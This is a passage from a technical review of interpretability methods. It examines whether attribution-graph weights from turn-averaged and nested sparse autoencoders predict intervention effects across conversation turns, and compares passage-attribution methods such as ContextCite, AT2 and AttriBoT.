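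The edge from the short turn has twice the weight of the edge from the long turn, but the long turn's edge has four times the measured effect. A rank correlation over these two edges would be −1, even though each weight exactly predicts what removing its source would do.

Dividing each effect by the length of the source turn corrects the order in this example but doesn't remove the factor $a$. Two features in the same turn can therefore still be ranked in the wrong order, like the earlier pair with activations of 10 and 1.

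How far this could lower a correlation depends on how much $a/n$ varies. For edges with positive weights,

$$\log W=\log S+\log\frac{a}{n}.$$

If the two terms on the right vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between log weights and log effects is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. Testing only the top edges would lower it further, because their weights span a narrower range. A two-turn conversation has about 295,000 possible edges between features, so the top 40 are about one in 7,400. If each term has a standard deviation of 1 and the selected log weights have a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation among the selected edges falls to 0.27. These standard deviations are invented, but they show that the correlation could be low even in a model where every weight is exact.

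### Is the shortfall due to curvature?

In this test, the mismatch may matter more than the usual explanation for imperfect agreement, which is that a first-order estimate ignores curvature. The intervention was probably small, since a vector of length one is a modest change to a feature with an activation of 8 or 10. Guo and colleagues found that predicted and measured effects were nearly identical for small pushes along SAE directions. If the pushes in this test were small enough for the model to respond almost linearly, the measured effects would nearly equal $S$, and most of the disagreement would come from the factor $a/n$.

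That inference is uncertain for two reasons. First, the experiment adds the vector at every token at once, so the total change grows with the length of the turn. Second, circuit tracing normally holds attention fixed when computing gradients. If Der and colleagues did the same but let attention respond in the experiment, the weights would miss part of the effect even for a very small vector.

Weights probably match measured effects more easily for edges within a single turn than for edges between turns. Within a turn, the residual stream carries whatever A adds at its own layer directly to B's layer, without passing through attention or an MLP. If the directions of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding a unit vector along A's direction at every token raises B by about 0.6 through this route alone, and the gradient includes the same amount. Influence between turns has to pass through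 attention, which is much less linear. Der and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of edges, so their correlations could be high mainly because of edges within a turn. Edges between turns matter most for tracing a late answer back to an early message.

### Why did turn-averaged features do worse?

Der and colleagues say they expected lower correlations from turn-averaged features, because averaging discards the part of the signal that changes quickly from token to token. This explanation is hard to square with the intervention, which is the same at every token. The weight of a per-token feature includes the covariance described earlier:

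$$W=\frac{\bar a}{n}\,S+\mathrm{cov}(a,s),$$

where $s$ stands for the slope at each token. The experiment adds the same vector everywhere, so nothing in a linear model's measured effect corresponds to the covariance. On this count the test should have favoured turn-averaged features, whose weights have no covariance term.

The nested SAE also counts against training on means as the explanation for the weaker correlations. In a separate analysis at layer 19, Der and colleagues found that about 99 per cent of its 128 most active features over a turn came from the inner group, which they had trained on turn means. They describe the nested SAE as in effect a turn-averaged SAE with half the capacity. If the same is true at the four layers in the graphs, the nested graphs consist almost entirely of features trained on means, yet they had the highest Pearson correlation.

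The difference might instead come from which edges were tested. Each kind of SAE has its own features and therefore its own top 40 edges. If activations vary more among the selected turn-averaged features, or their weights fall in a narrower range, their correlations would be lower even if the weights were equally accurate. A first check would be to compare the spread of activations, turn lengths and weights across the three sets of edges. Without that check, the ranking is weak evidence that turn-averaged weights are less accurate, though they did predict the results of this intervention less well.

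### What the signs establish

The mismatch doesn't affect the agreement in sign. For a turn-averaged feature, $a$ and $n$ are both positive, so multiplying by $a/n$ can't change the sign. The result therefore supports the limited claim that, for nearly all of the strongest edges, adding a little more of the source moves the target in the predicted direction.

For per-token and nested features, even exact weights could have the wrong sign. For example, a source turn might have four tokens with slopes of 0.5, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, and a feature that is active only at the first token, with an activation of 6. The weight is 6 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.75, but adding a unit vector at all four tokens lowers the target by 0.4. The signs nearly always agreed, so such conflicts must be rare among the strongest edges.

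However, the sign test is easier to pass than a score of about 100 per cent suggests. The strongest edges usually have slopes well away from zero, so their signs are the hardest to get wrong. If "highest-weighted" means the largest positive values, every tested weight was positive, and a method that always predicted an increase would have scored just as well. The test would be more informative if it also included edges with strongly negative weights and edges chosen at random.

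### An intervention that matches the weight

A cleaner test would scale the change by the feature's activation. At each token $t$ of the source turn, the experimenter subtracts $a_{A,t}\,\hat d_A$, which removes the feature's contribution from the model's activations. In a linear model, the target falls by

$$\sum_{t\in T_A}a_{A,t}\,(\hat d_A\cdot g_t)=nW .$$

Dividing the measured drop by $n$ gives $W$, as in the last row of the table. This works for all three kinds of SAE, because per-token features lose their contribution only where they are active. The division also puts weights and effects on the same scale, so researchers can report the average error as well as a correlation.

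Removing a whole feature can reveal errors due to curvature. To check the gradient separately, the experimenter could subtract a tenth of the feature's contribution and multiply the measured drop by ten. If this scaled drop matched the weight but the drop from full removal didn't, curvature would be the likely cause. If the scaled drop also differed from the weight, the problem would more probably be in how the researchers computed the gradient, for example in holding attention fixed.

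Der and colleagues could answer part of this question without new interventions. For turn-averaged features, $nW/a$ recovers $S$, the effect a linear model would show under the original experiment. They could correlate $nW/a$ with the 12,000 effects they have already measured for those features. A correlation close to 1 would mean that the mismatch caused most of the disagreement. If the correlation barely changed, the weights themselves would be in doubt.

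Removal also suits what researchers want to use the graphs for. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) describes looking for important features in transcripts of concerning behaviour, then using attribution graphs to understand that behaviour more fully. Someone who finds a feature for distress in such a transcript wants to know whether the model would have responded differently without it, which adding a little more distress would not show.

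### When averaging over the target is exact

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, justify averaging more clearly, but only over the target's tokens. They wanted to group a model's answers to a question both by meaning and by the internal features behind them. They sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They then used activation times gradient to estimate how much each transcoder feature in the question influenced each token of an answer, and averaged over the answer's tokens. Each source in their method is a feature at a single token, whereas Der and colleagues average over both the source turn and the target turn.

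Suppose an experimenter changes a source feature and measures the effect $\tau_t$ on the model's score for token $t$ of a fixed answer with $T$ tokens. Cho and colleagues prove that the effect on the average score is

$$\tau_{\text{mean}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t .$$

The effect on the average score is the average after the change minus the average before it, which equals the average of the token-by-token differences. This equality is exact however nonlinear the model is, because it concerns measured effects rather than estimates. It also holds for B's average pre-activation over a target turn.

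Averaging token-level weights over a turn can cancel their errors. If the weights for two tokens are 2 and 0 and the true effects are both 1, the average weight is exactly right although both token-level weights are wrong. The error of the average can never be larger than the average size of the token-level errors, and it may be much smaller. That is a good reason to use averaged weights for questions about a whole turn, but accurate turn-level weights are only weak evidence that the token-level weights are accurate.

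Averaging hides opposing effects. A feature that raises one token's score by 3 and lowers another's by 3 has an average effect of zero, the same as a feature that does nothing. Cho and colleagues therefore interpret their weights as average effects over an answer, where the effects may vary from token to token. Averaging the sizes of the effects without their signs would distinguish the two features.

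Averaging over a long turn could lose considerable detail, judging by measurements that Cho and colleagues made on Qwen3-4B. They compared the 100 features with the largest attributions for different tokens in an answer. Neighbouring tokens shared many of these features, but tokens about ten apart shared no more than tokens from different answers to the same question. By another measure of similarity, the distance was about 13 tokens. A turn of 180 tokens may therefore combine many different patterns of influence, and its average may not describe any part of it well.

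There is no equally simple identity for the source. In the earlier example, either of two inputs alone can keep a capped output at its maximum. If those inputs are the same feature at two tokens, removing it at either token alone has no effect, so the average effect is zero, but removing it at both lowers the output by 1. The effect of changing a feature throughout a source turn can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of its effects at each token. The two are guaranteed to be equal only in a linear model.

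### Steering five or ten features together

Cho and colleagues also tested averaged attributions by intervention, and their design avoids the mismatch in scale. For each group of answers, they chose a representative answer and took the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions to it, ignoring signs. They changed each feature in proportion to its activation $h_f$, at the exact token and layer where it was active:

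$$\Delta h_f=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(A_f)\,h_f ,$$

where $A_f$ is the feature's attribution and $\varepsilon$ the strength. At $\varepsilon=-1$, features that support the answer go to zero and features that oppose it double, so the answer should become less likely. At $\varepsilon=1$, the reverse happens. Multiplying each change by the gradient gives a first-order prediction of

$$\varepsilon\sum_f|A_f| ,$$

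which is a straight line through zero.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over nine settings of the grouping method. The outcome is a score for how strongly the model favours the answers in the group.

| Strength $\varepsilon$ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, 5 features | −1.87 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Change in score, 10 features | −2.83 | −0.96 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

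With ten features, the smallest changes produced symmetrical effects of −0.20 and 0.20, as a first-order estimate requires. Extrapolating linearly to full strength predicts effects of −2 and 2, but the measured effects were −2.83 and 0.60. The direction was still right on average, although the linear extrapolation overstated the positive effect more than threefold.

There were also many failures that the averages don't show. For each group, Cho and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the strength of the intervention, $\varepsilon$, and the change in score. This measures only how steadily the score rises as $\varepsilon$ increases, not how well weights match effects, and it would be 1 if the score always rose. With features of both signs included, the correlation averaged between 0.22 and 0.49 for Qwen3-8B, depending on the settings, and between 0.68 and 0.84 for the smaller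 Qwen3-4B.

Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, differed even more between the two models. Correlations were between 0.31 and 0.52 for Qwen3-4B but within 0.1 of zero for Qwen3-8B. The setting that should have lowered Qwen3-8B's scores the most raised them by about 4 to 5. Although the models are from the same family and were tested in the same way, their results support opposite conclusions about whether averaged attributions find features that control an answer.

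Cho and colleagues came closer to testing influence between turns when they applied the method to steps of mathematical reasoning in Qwen3-0.6B. They tested whether features chosen for an earlier step could shift the model's choice among possible versions of a later one. The correlation averaged only 0.13 over 9,536 groups, but this average hides the first step's influence. The correlation was 0.64 from the first step to the second, and close to zero for most pairs that didn't involve the first step.

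These experiments all change several features at once, so they can't show whether each weight is right. If effects add up, one feature with an effect of 10 and nine with no effect would produce the same total as ten features with an effect of 1 each. The table does contain some indirect evidence about ranking. Going from five features to ten increased the negative effect at full strength by about half. If the features acted independently, the top five contributed roughly twice as much as the next five, as they should if the ranking is useful.

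The steering correlations don't show how much of a behaviour the chosen features account for, either. Barez and colleagues describe a measure that does. The experimenter copies the features' values from an input that produces the behaviour into a run on an input that doesn't, and calculates

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{reference}}}{M_{\text{behaviour}}-M_{\text{reference}}} ,$$

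averaged over pairs of inputs. If a model scores 0.2 for flattery on a neutral prompt and 0.8 on one that invites flattery, and copying the features raises the neutral score to 0.65, they recover 75 per cent of the difference. Ten features with a perfect steering correlation could recover only 5 per cent, if the score rose steadily but by very little.

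## Does agreement fall as the conversation grows?

Agreement between weights and measured effects falls as conversations grow from two turns to six, but the cause is unknown. Der and colleagues report this decline in the correlations from their intervention test and mention no exception among the three kinds of SAE.

Nearly all of the signs were right in every graph, including the six-turn ones. In longer conversations, the weights still predict which way a target will move, but they are worse at predicting which edges matter most and by how much.

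A six-turn conversation is short, about 1,100 tokens or a couple of pages at the training data's average of roughly 180 tokens per turn. A two-turn conversation is just one message and one reply. A trend over this range can't show whether the correlations keep falling or level off in longer conversations, such as those with more than 50 turns.

### The same edge doesn't get worse

Adding turns to a conversation can't change the edges that were already there. Attention only carries information forwards, so later turns can't alter the model's activations in earlier ones. An edge from turn 1 to turn 2 has the same weight, and an intervention on it has the same effect, whether the conversation stops there or continues for four more turns.

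The lower correlations in longer conversations must therefore have another cause. Edges into later turns may be harder to predict, or the top 40 may contain a different mix of edges. The conversations may also differ in content, because Der and colleagues used a separate set for each of the three lengths, and people who exchange six messages with a chatbot may ask for different things from those who stop after one answer.

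A simple control would be to shorten each six-turn conversation to its first two and first four turns, then compare the graphs for these versions with the graph for the full conversation. The researchers could also calculate agreement separately for targets in each turn. If agreement were lower for targets in turn 6 than for targets in turn 2 of the same conversations, differences between conversations couldn't explain the drop.

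Attribution may be harder in later turns. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the number of independent directions along which two language models' activations vary at each position in a text. The number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. They also found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation. An SAE that uses a similar number of active features at every position may therefore describe later text less well. The study used ordinary documents, though, and didn't test attribution weights.

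### Do small errors build up?

Der and colleagues suggest that longer sequences accumulate more "higher-order effects that a first-order approximation omits". They didn't test this, but the idea is easy to illustrate. Suppose a change $\delta$ in the source alters a middle feature by $m$, which in turn alters the target by $b$. If both steps curve slightly, then

$$m=s_1\delta+\tfrac12c_1\delta^2,\qquad b=s_2m+\tfrac12c_2m^2,$$

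where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the curvatures. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$b=s_1s_2\,\delta+\tfrac12\big(s_2c_1+s_1^2c_2\big)\delta^2+\cdots$$

The attribution weight includes only the term $s_1s_2\,\delta$. The second step passes on the curvature of the first and adds its own.

If each step has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 0.2, and the starting feature changes by 1, the middle feature moves by 1.1 and the target by 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.1² = 1.221. The first-order estimate is 1 at both steps, so the true effect exceeds it by 10 per cent after one step and 22 per cent after two, and would exceed it by 37 per cent after a third step of the same kind.

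However, errors like these don't necessarily lower a correlation. If every effect were 22 per cent larger than its weight, the correlation would still be perfect. Accumulated error can explain the results only if it varies more from edge to edge in longer conversations. That could happen if a six-turn graph mixes edges within a turn with edges that span several turns.

The explanation also needs to include what increases as a conversation gets longer. The number of routes increases, because a signal from turn 1 to turn 6 can travel directly or pass through the turns in between. The number of layers stays the same, so these errors would differ from the ones that Ameisen and colleagues saw growing from layer to layer.

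Adding up separately measured errors can overstate their combined effect. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with SAE reconstructions, first one layer at a time and then all together. Each replacement made the model worse at predicting text. With ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers did far less damage than the sum of the separate losses, especially when few features could be active, possibly because an early replacement had already destroyed some of what a later one would have damaged. The experiment combined errors across layers, so it doesn't show what happens across turns.

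The most direct way to test whether curvature causes the drop in agreement is to make the intervention smaller. In the two-step example, reducing the change from 1 to 0.1 cuts the excess from 22 per cent to 2 per cent. If curvature does cause the drop, the six-turn correlations should approach the two-turn ones as the added vector shrinks.

### Other possible causes

Der and colleagues don't discuss three other effects that could produce the same trend.

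One reason agreement could fall is the mismatch between the weights and the intervention. For turn-averaged features, they differ by a factor of activation divided by turn length. A six-turn conversation can have six different turn lengths, compared with at most two in a two-turn conversation. If this factor varies more in longer conversations, the correlation will fall even though every weight is exact. For example, suppose the log of the measured effects has a standard deviation of 1 and the factor is unrelated to the effects. If the standard deviation of the log of the factor grows from 0.5 to 1, the correlation between log weights and log effects falls from 0.89 to 0.71.

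The factor may not vary much more in practice, because a short question and a long answer already differ greatly in length. Der and colleagues could check this with the activations and turn lengths they already have.

Another possible cause is the choice of edges. The test covered 40 edges per graph at every length, although the number of possible edges grows roughly sevenfold. The counts in the table include only edges between features and are based on an assumed 128 active features per turn and layer.

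| Turns | Possible edges | Share in the top 40 | Pairs of turns that link two different turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 294,912 | 1 in 7,400 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 983,040 | 1 in 24,600 | 6 of 10 |
| 6 | 2,064,384 | 1 in 51,600 | 15 of 21 |

Stricter selection can lower a correlation by narrowing the range of weights, but this effect is probably small. If the weights followed a normal distribution, the top 40 would be only about a tenth less spread out at six turns than at two. If a few weights were far larger than the rest, the spread could increase.

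The share of pairs that link different turns, shown in the last column, may matter more. It more than doubles from two turns to six, and edges between turns are probably harder to predict than edges within a turn. If the top 40 contain more edges between turns in longer conversations, agreement could fall even if predictions become no less accurate for either kind of edge.

But many of the added edges may be too weak to reach the top 40. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step of a model's written reasoning affects later steps. The average influence dropped rapidly over the first few steps and then levelled off into a long tail. If conversation turns behave like reasoning steps, the strongest edges in a six-turn graph still mostly connect a turn to itself or to a nearby turn.

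A third possible cause is that the added vectors change where the model attends. Suppose a token in the target turn gives a share $p$ of its attention to the source turn and the rest to other turns. Let $c$ be what it reads from the source turn, and $c'$ what it reads from elsewhere, both measured along the target feature's direction. Adding $\varepsilon$ units of the source feature raises $c$ by $\varepsilon v$, but it also raises the source turn's attention score by $\varepsilon q$. To first order, the target changes by

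$$\varepsilon\big[\,p\,v+p(1-p)\,q\,(c-c')\,\big].$$

A gradient that holds attention fixed includes only $p\,v$. The size of the part it leaves out, relative to $p\,v$, is proportional to $1-p$. If attention is spread evenly over the turns, $p$ is a half in a two-turn conversation and a sixth in a six-turn one, so $1-p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The weights would then leave out relatively more of the effect in longer conversations.

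This explanation applies only if Der and colleagues held attention fixed when they computed the gradients and let it respond during the interventions. Unlike a mismatch caused by curvature, this one wouldn't go away with a smaller vector, because $\varepsilon$ multiplies both parts of the effect equally.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Add a much smaller vector | The drop with length shrinks |
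| Mismatch between weight and intervention | Remove the source's own contribution at each token and divide the effect by turn length | The drop shrinks |
| Different mix of edges | Measure agreement separately within and between turns | Each kind of edge shows little drop |
| Stricter selection | Test the same share of edges at each length: 40, 133 and 280 | The drop shrinks |
| Changes in attention | Hold attention fixed during the intervention | The drop shrinks, but persists with a small vector if attention is free to change |

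Researchers should change one thing at a time, because several of these causes could be acting at once. For example, removing a feature with an activation of 10 fixes the mismatch, but it is a much larger change than adding a vector of length one, so it could introduce more curvature.

None of these changes would show whether the number of turns or the number of tokens matters. To separate the two, researchers could compare conversations of about 600 tokens with two, four or six turns, and then four-turn conversations with 300, 600 or 1,200 tokens. If agreement falls only in the second set, the cause is the amount of text, and a single long answer would lower agreement as much as several short exchanges of the same total length.

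### How can a graph explain more but predict less?

While the correlations fell, two other measures of the graphs, completeness and replacement, improved. Ameisen and colleagues introduced both to measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from features and input tokens rather than error nodes.

For completeness, let $I_v$ be the influence of node $v$ on the model's output, and $e_v$ the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. Then

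$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_v I_v\,(1-e_v)}{\sum_v I_v}.$$

If an influential node gets 20 per cent of its input from errors, the graph still receives credit for the other 80 per cent.

The replacement score is stricter because it concerns whole paths. It is the share of influence that starts at the input tokens and reaches the output entirely through features. Error nodes have no inputs, so every path to the output starts at either an input token or an error node. If 80 per cent of the input is explained at every step, a path with two steps scores 0.8² = 0.64, and one with four steps scores 0.41.

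On one prompt, a graph that Ameisen and colleagues built with their cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Longer paths could explain the drop. If the paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders, as in their example about capitals, the rule of thumb gives replacement scores of 0.60 and 0.40.

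When error nodes dominate a graph, it can become useless for tracing causes. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Der and colleagues calculated both scores for unpruned graphs of 300 conversations of the same three lengths, and both rose with length. At every length, the nested SAE scored highest, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged one. The turn-averaged SAE probably comes last because it leaves out token-specific information, which then ends up in the error nodes. When the researchers used this SAE to reconstruct single tokens, its normalised squared error was 1.799, higher than the 1 that would result from predicting zero for every token.

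They conclude that the nested SAE is better suited to turn-level attribution than a per-token SAE whose features are pooled afterwards. That is a fair claim about coverage, but the per-token SAE had the higher rank correlation in the intervention test.

Coverage can rise while agreement falls, because neither coverage score measures whether a weight is correct. Suppose two features contribute 6 and 3 to a target and an error node contributes 1, so that features supply 90 per cent of the input. If interventions showed that the features' real effects were 3 and 6, the graph would have ranked them in the wrong order, but its completeness would still be 90 per cent.

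The scores can also overstate the importance of features, because the influence calculation ignores signs. If two features contribute 5 and −5 and an error node contributes 1, the features get credit for 10/11 (91 per cent) of the input, even though they cancel out and all of the net input comes from the error node.

Turn-level graphs may be especially prone to this. The 14-turn graph described earlier has 7,239 nodes, 71 more than the maximum number of features. The difference matches one error node per turn and layer (56), one input node per turn (14) and one output node. Each error node would then combine everything the SAE missed in one turn at one layer, so opposing errors would cancel before scoring. Opposing contributions from the features, of which there are up to 128 per turn and layer, don't cancel because each feature has its own node.

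Lengthening a conversation could raise completeness while lowering agreement. Suppose a target in a two-turn conversation receives 60 units of input from features and 20 from errors, for a completeness of 75 per cent. In a longer conversation, earlier turns add 38 units from features and 2 from errors, which raises completeness to 82 per cent. If the added influence passes through attention and is harder to predict, the graph covers more of the computation, but its weights are less reliable.

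Der and colleagues offer two untested hypotheses for the rise. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or input tokens may account for a smaller share of total influence. The second is hard to reconcile with the replacement score, which is the share of influence that starts at the input tokens. If that share fell, the score should fall too, unless they use "total influence" in another sense.

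The rise is evidence against one possible reason for the weaker correlations, that the SAEs represent later turns much worse, as the growing complexity that Lubana and colleagues found might suggest. If they did, error nodes would probably become more important, but by these measures they became less important. This is weak evidence because of the way the scores handle signs.

### Documents of up to 30,000 tokens

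The longest texts in the study are far longer than six turns, but the researchers used them only to see which features the SAEs would find. They took documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a long-text benchmark, and treated each as a single turn. These documents are roughly 150 times longer than the average training example. An SAE trained on averages can process them unmodified because the average of 30,000 vectors has the same number of entries as the average of 180.

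The researchers present two examples, chosen from about 50 documents. One is a 26,920-token analysis of investment in technology and AI companies, and the other is a 30,023-token document that opens with a research paper on drawing grass in real time. They sorted the features they found into 11 topics across the two documents. Turn-averaged features covered all 11 topics, nested features covered 8, and per-token features covered 7. The per-token SAE found no feature for macroeconomics in the investment document and none for computer graphics in the other.

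The topic count isn't a test of accuracy, because Der and colleagues didn't compare the features with an independent summary of each document, as they had for ordinary turns. In their short account of the work, they state that the improvement in feature quality extends to turns 150 times longer than average. The two examples, which they chose by hand, make that plausible but can't show how often it holds.

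Neither example involved an attribution graph or an intervention on an edge, so neither shows whether attribution weights are accurate at this length. The average can correctly list macroeconomics among a document's topics even if the attribution method's estimate of how that topic affects the model's answer is far off. Few if any studies so far appear to have tested feature-to-feature weights by intervention at this length.

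Such a test would first have to divide the document, because a graph that treats it as a single turn has no edges between its passages and can't show which passage influenced another. Dividing the investment document into 180-token pieces gives about 150 pieces and, with the same four layers, 1.1 billion possible edges between features. The top 40 would be one edge in every 28 million. Using ten larger pieces would reduce the possible edges to 5.4 million, but each edge between two pieces would average over more than 7 million token pairs. Researchers would therefore need to test several ways of dividing the same document, since a drop in agreement could come from the size of the pieces as well as the length of the text.

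## Do attributions to passages of text pass the same kind of test?

A similar test for passage attributions removes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the effect with the score. The best methods do well on this test for sentences and paragraphs, but they have an advantage over feature weights because they calculate their scores from other deletions of the same text. Methods that use a gradient, as feature weights do, are less accurate on this test.

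### Scoring a fixed response

In text ablation, the response $R$ stays fixed. After removing passages from the context $C$, the researcher calculates how probable exactly the same words would now be as a response to the query $Q$. The model doesn't write a new answer, so each ablation needs only one forward pass. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_i \log p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

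The fall in this number corresponds to the change in a target feature's pre-activation in the earlier experiments. A fall of 1 means the response is about 2.7 times less likely. The number depends on the response's wording, so it can fall even if the model would still give the same answer in other words.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite* (2024), judge attribution scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the $k$ passages with the highest scores:

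$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus\text{top }k,\,Q).$$

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from research on training data, covers all the passages. The researcher removes many random subsets, usually keeping each passage with probability one half. For each subset removed, the prediction is the sum of the remaining passages' scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities of the response.

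Suppose a question comes with four passages, and the answer has a log-probability of −2 given all four. Removing passage 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 4, 2, 1 or 0 respectively, and removing several lowers it by the sum of their effects. An attribution method gives the passages scores of 5, 1, 2 and 0. Its top-1 drop is 4, the highest possible. Its top-2 drop is 5, because its two highest-scored passages are 1 and 3, but removing 1 and 2 would have given 6. The table shows how to calculate the LDS from five ablations.

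| Passages kept | Sum of their scores | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | −3 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | −6 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | −8 |

Only the first two rows are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.9. Like other rank correlations, the LDS does not depend on the scale of the scores. The top-$k$ drop is an even less demanding test because it depends only on which $k$ passages have the highest scores.

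### Fitting a line to random ablations

ContextCite obtains its scores by fitting a simple model to the results of random ablations. Let $v_i$ be 1 if passage $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $p(v)$ be the probability of the original response. The method looks for weights $w_i$ such that

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i .$$

The left-hand side is the logit, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better than a probability does. The fit penalises the size of the weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

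In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a 98-sentence article. ContextCite used 32 random ablations and gave two sentences weights of 58.1 and 33.9, while the third-highest weight was 3.06. The effect of removing both sentences was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Fitting 98 weights to 32 measurements works only because most sentences don't matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. For 95 per cent of statements, at most 11 source sentences were relevant in news summarisation and at most 6 in question answering, even when the source had hundreds. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant passages, but only with the logarithm of the total number of passages.

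The researchers also plotted predicted against actual logits for 16 randomly chosen examples from each of three data sets, this time fitting each line to 256 ablations. The table summarises the Spearman correlations. Its average sentence counts come from larger samples of the same data sets.

| Data set | Average sentences in the text | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail (news summaries) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
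| Natural Questions (answers from Wikipedia) | 103 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| TyDi QA (answers from Wikipedia) | 166 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A linear model therefore describes most of these responses well. A user can check whether it does so for a particular response by setting aside a few ablations and calculating the LDS on them, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend. This check is practical because it takes little compute, and researchers could do the same with interventions on features.

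### Can the model's internals replace the ablations?

ContextCite with 32 ablations takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the ablations can run in parallel and the same ones can be used to attribute every sentence of the response. A method could use less compute by predicting the abl
ation results from what the model has already computed, as feature weights are also meant to do.

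Gradient-based attribution did worse than ContextCite in all of the comparisons. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried gradient times input, the method closest to the formula for feature edges, and found it less effective than using the size of the gradient alone. One likely reason is that gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a word's vector to zero, whereas the experiment deletes the word. Deleting a sentence is also a large change, so a first-order estimate of its effect may be poor.

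Attention averaged over all heads and layers is another candidate. It came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, so a user can't rely on it for a new model. An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a position, but not what it reads or whether later layers use it. Averaging also treats a head that copies the relevant fact the same as one that attends to punctuation.

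Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the attention weights but learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives passage $s$ the score

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the response. If all the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are equal, this is just averaged attention. AT2 starts from there and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of ablations on a set of training texts. It then uses the same coefficients for any new text.

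Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. The researchers masked tokens so that no head could attend to them, rather than deleting them. They tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six data sets, using the LDS and the top-5 drop. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered from a supplied text, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning first. AT2 did better than averaged attention and the gradient throughout, and about as well as a separate linear fit for each response using many ablations. It worked nearly as well when the training texts came from a general collection of instructions.

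In one football question, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal that a player had kicked. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the answer.

Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Compared with running 32 ablations per response, it saves enough computation to make up for its training after about 2,000 responses.

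AT2 is the most relevant of these methods for a comparison with feature attribution, because it uses internal signals to predict the effects of interventions that nobody has yet made on the text in question. It succeeds after calibration on real interventions, but the usual feature weights aren't calibrated this way. A high AT2 coefficient means that a head's attention helps predict which tokens matter, but it doesn't establish that the head carries their influence, since another head that attends to the same tokens could be carrying it.

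### Tokens, sentences and paragraphs

The size of the passages affects how well their summed scores predict the effect of removing them. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words, its LDS was lower than for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. For example, the effect of removing "not" from a sentence depends on which other words remain. AT2 is more flexible about passage size, since coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences.

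*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) compares the leave-one-out scores of paragraphs with those of their sentences. A passage's score is the fall in the response's log-probability when that passage alone is removed. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the Pearson correlation between paragraphs' scores and the sums of their sentences' scores was 0.97.

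That result is good enough to justify a shortcut. AttriBoT first scores whole paragraphs, keeps the few highest-scoring ones, and scores sentences only within those. If it keeps two of ten paragraphs, it doesn't have to test the sentences in the other eight. But the high correlation doesn't guarantee that the sums are right for each paragraph. Most paragraphs in HotpotQA are distractors, which probably have scores near zero, so a few relevant paragraphs could account for most of the correlation.

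AttriBoT saves more time by scoring the large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. With all its shortcuts, the method can be more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out scoring.

### When effects don't add up

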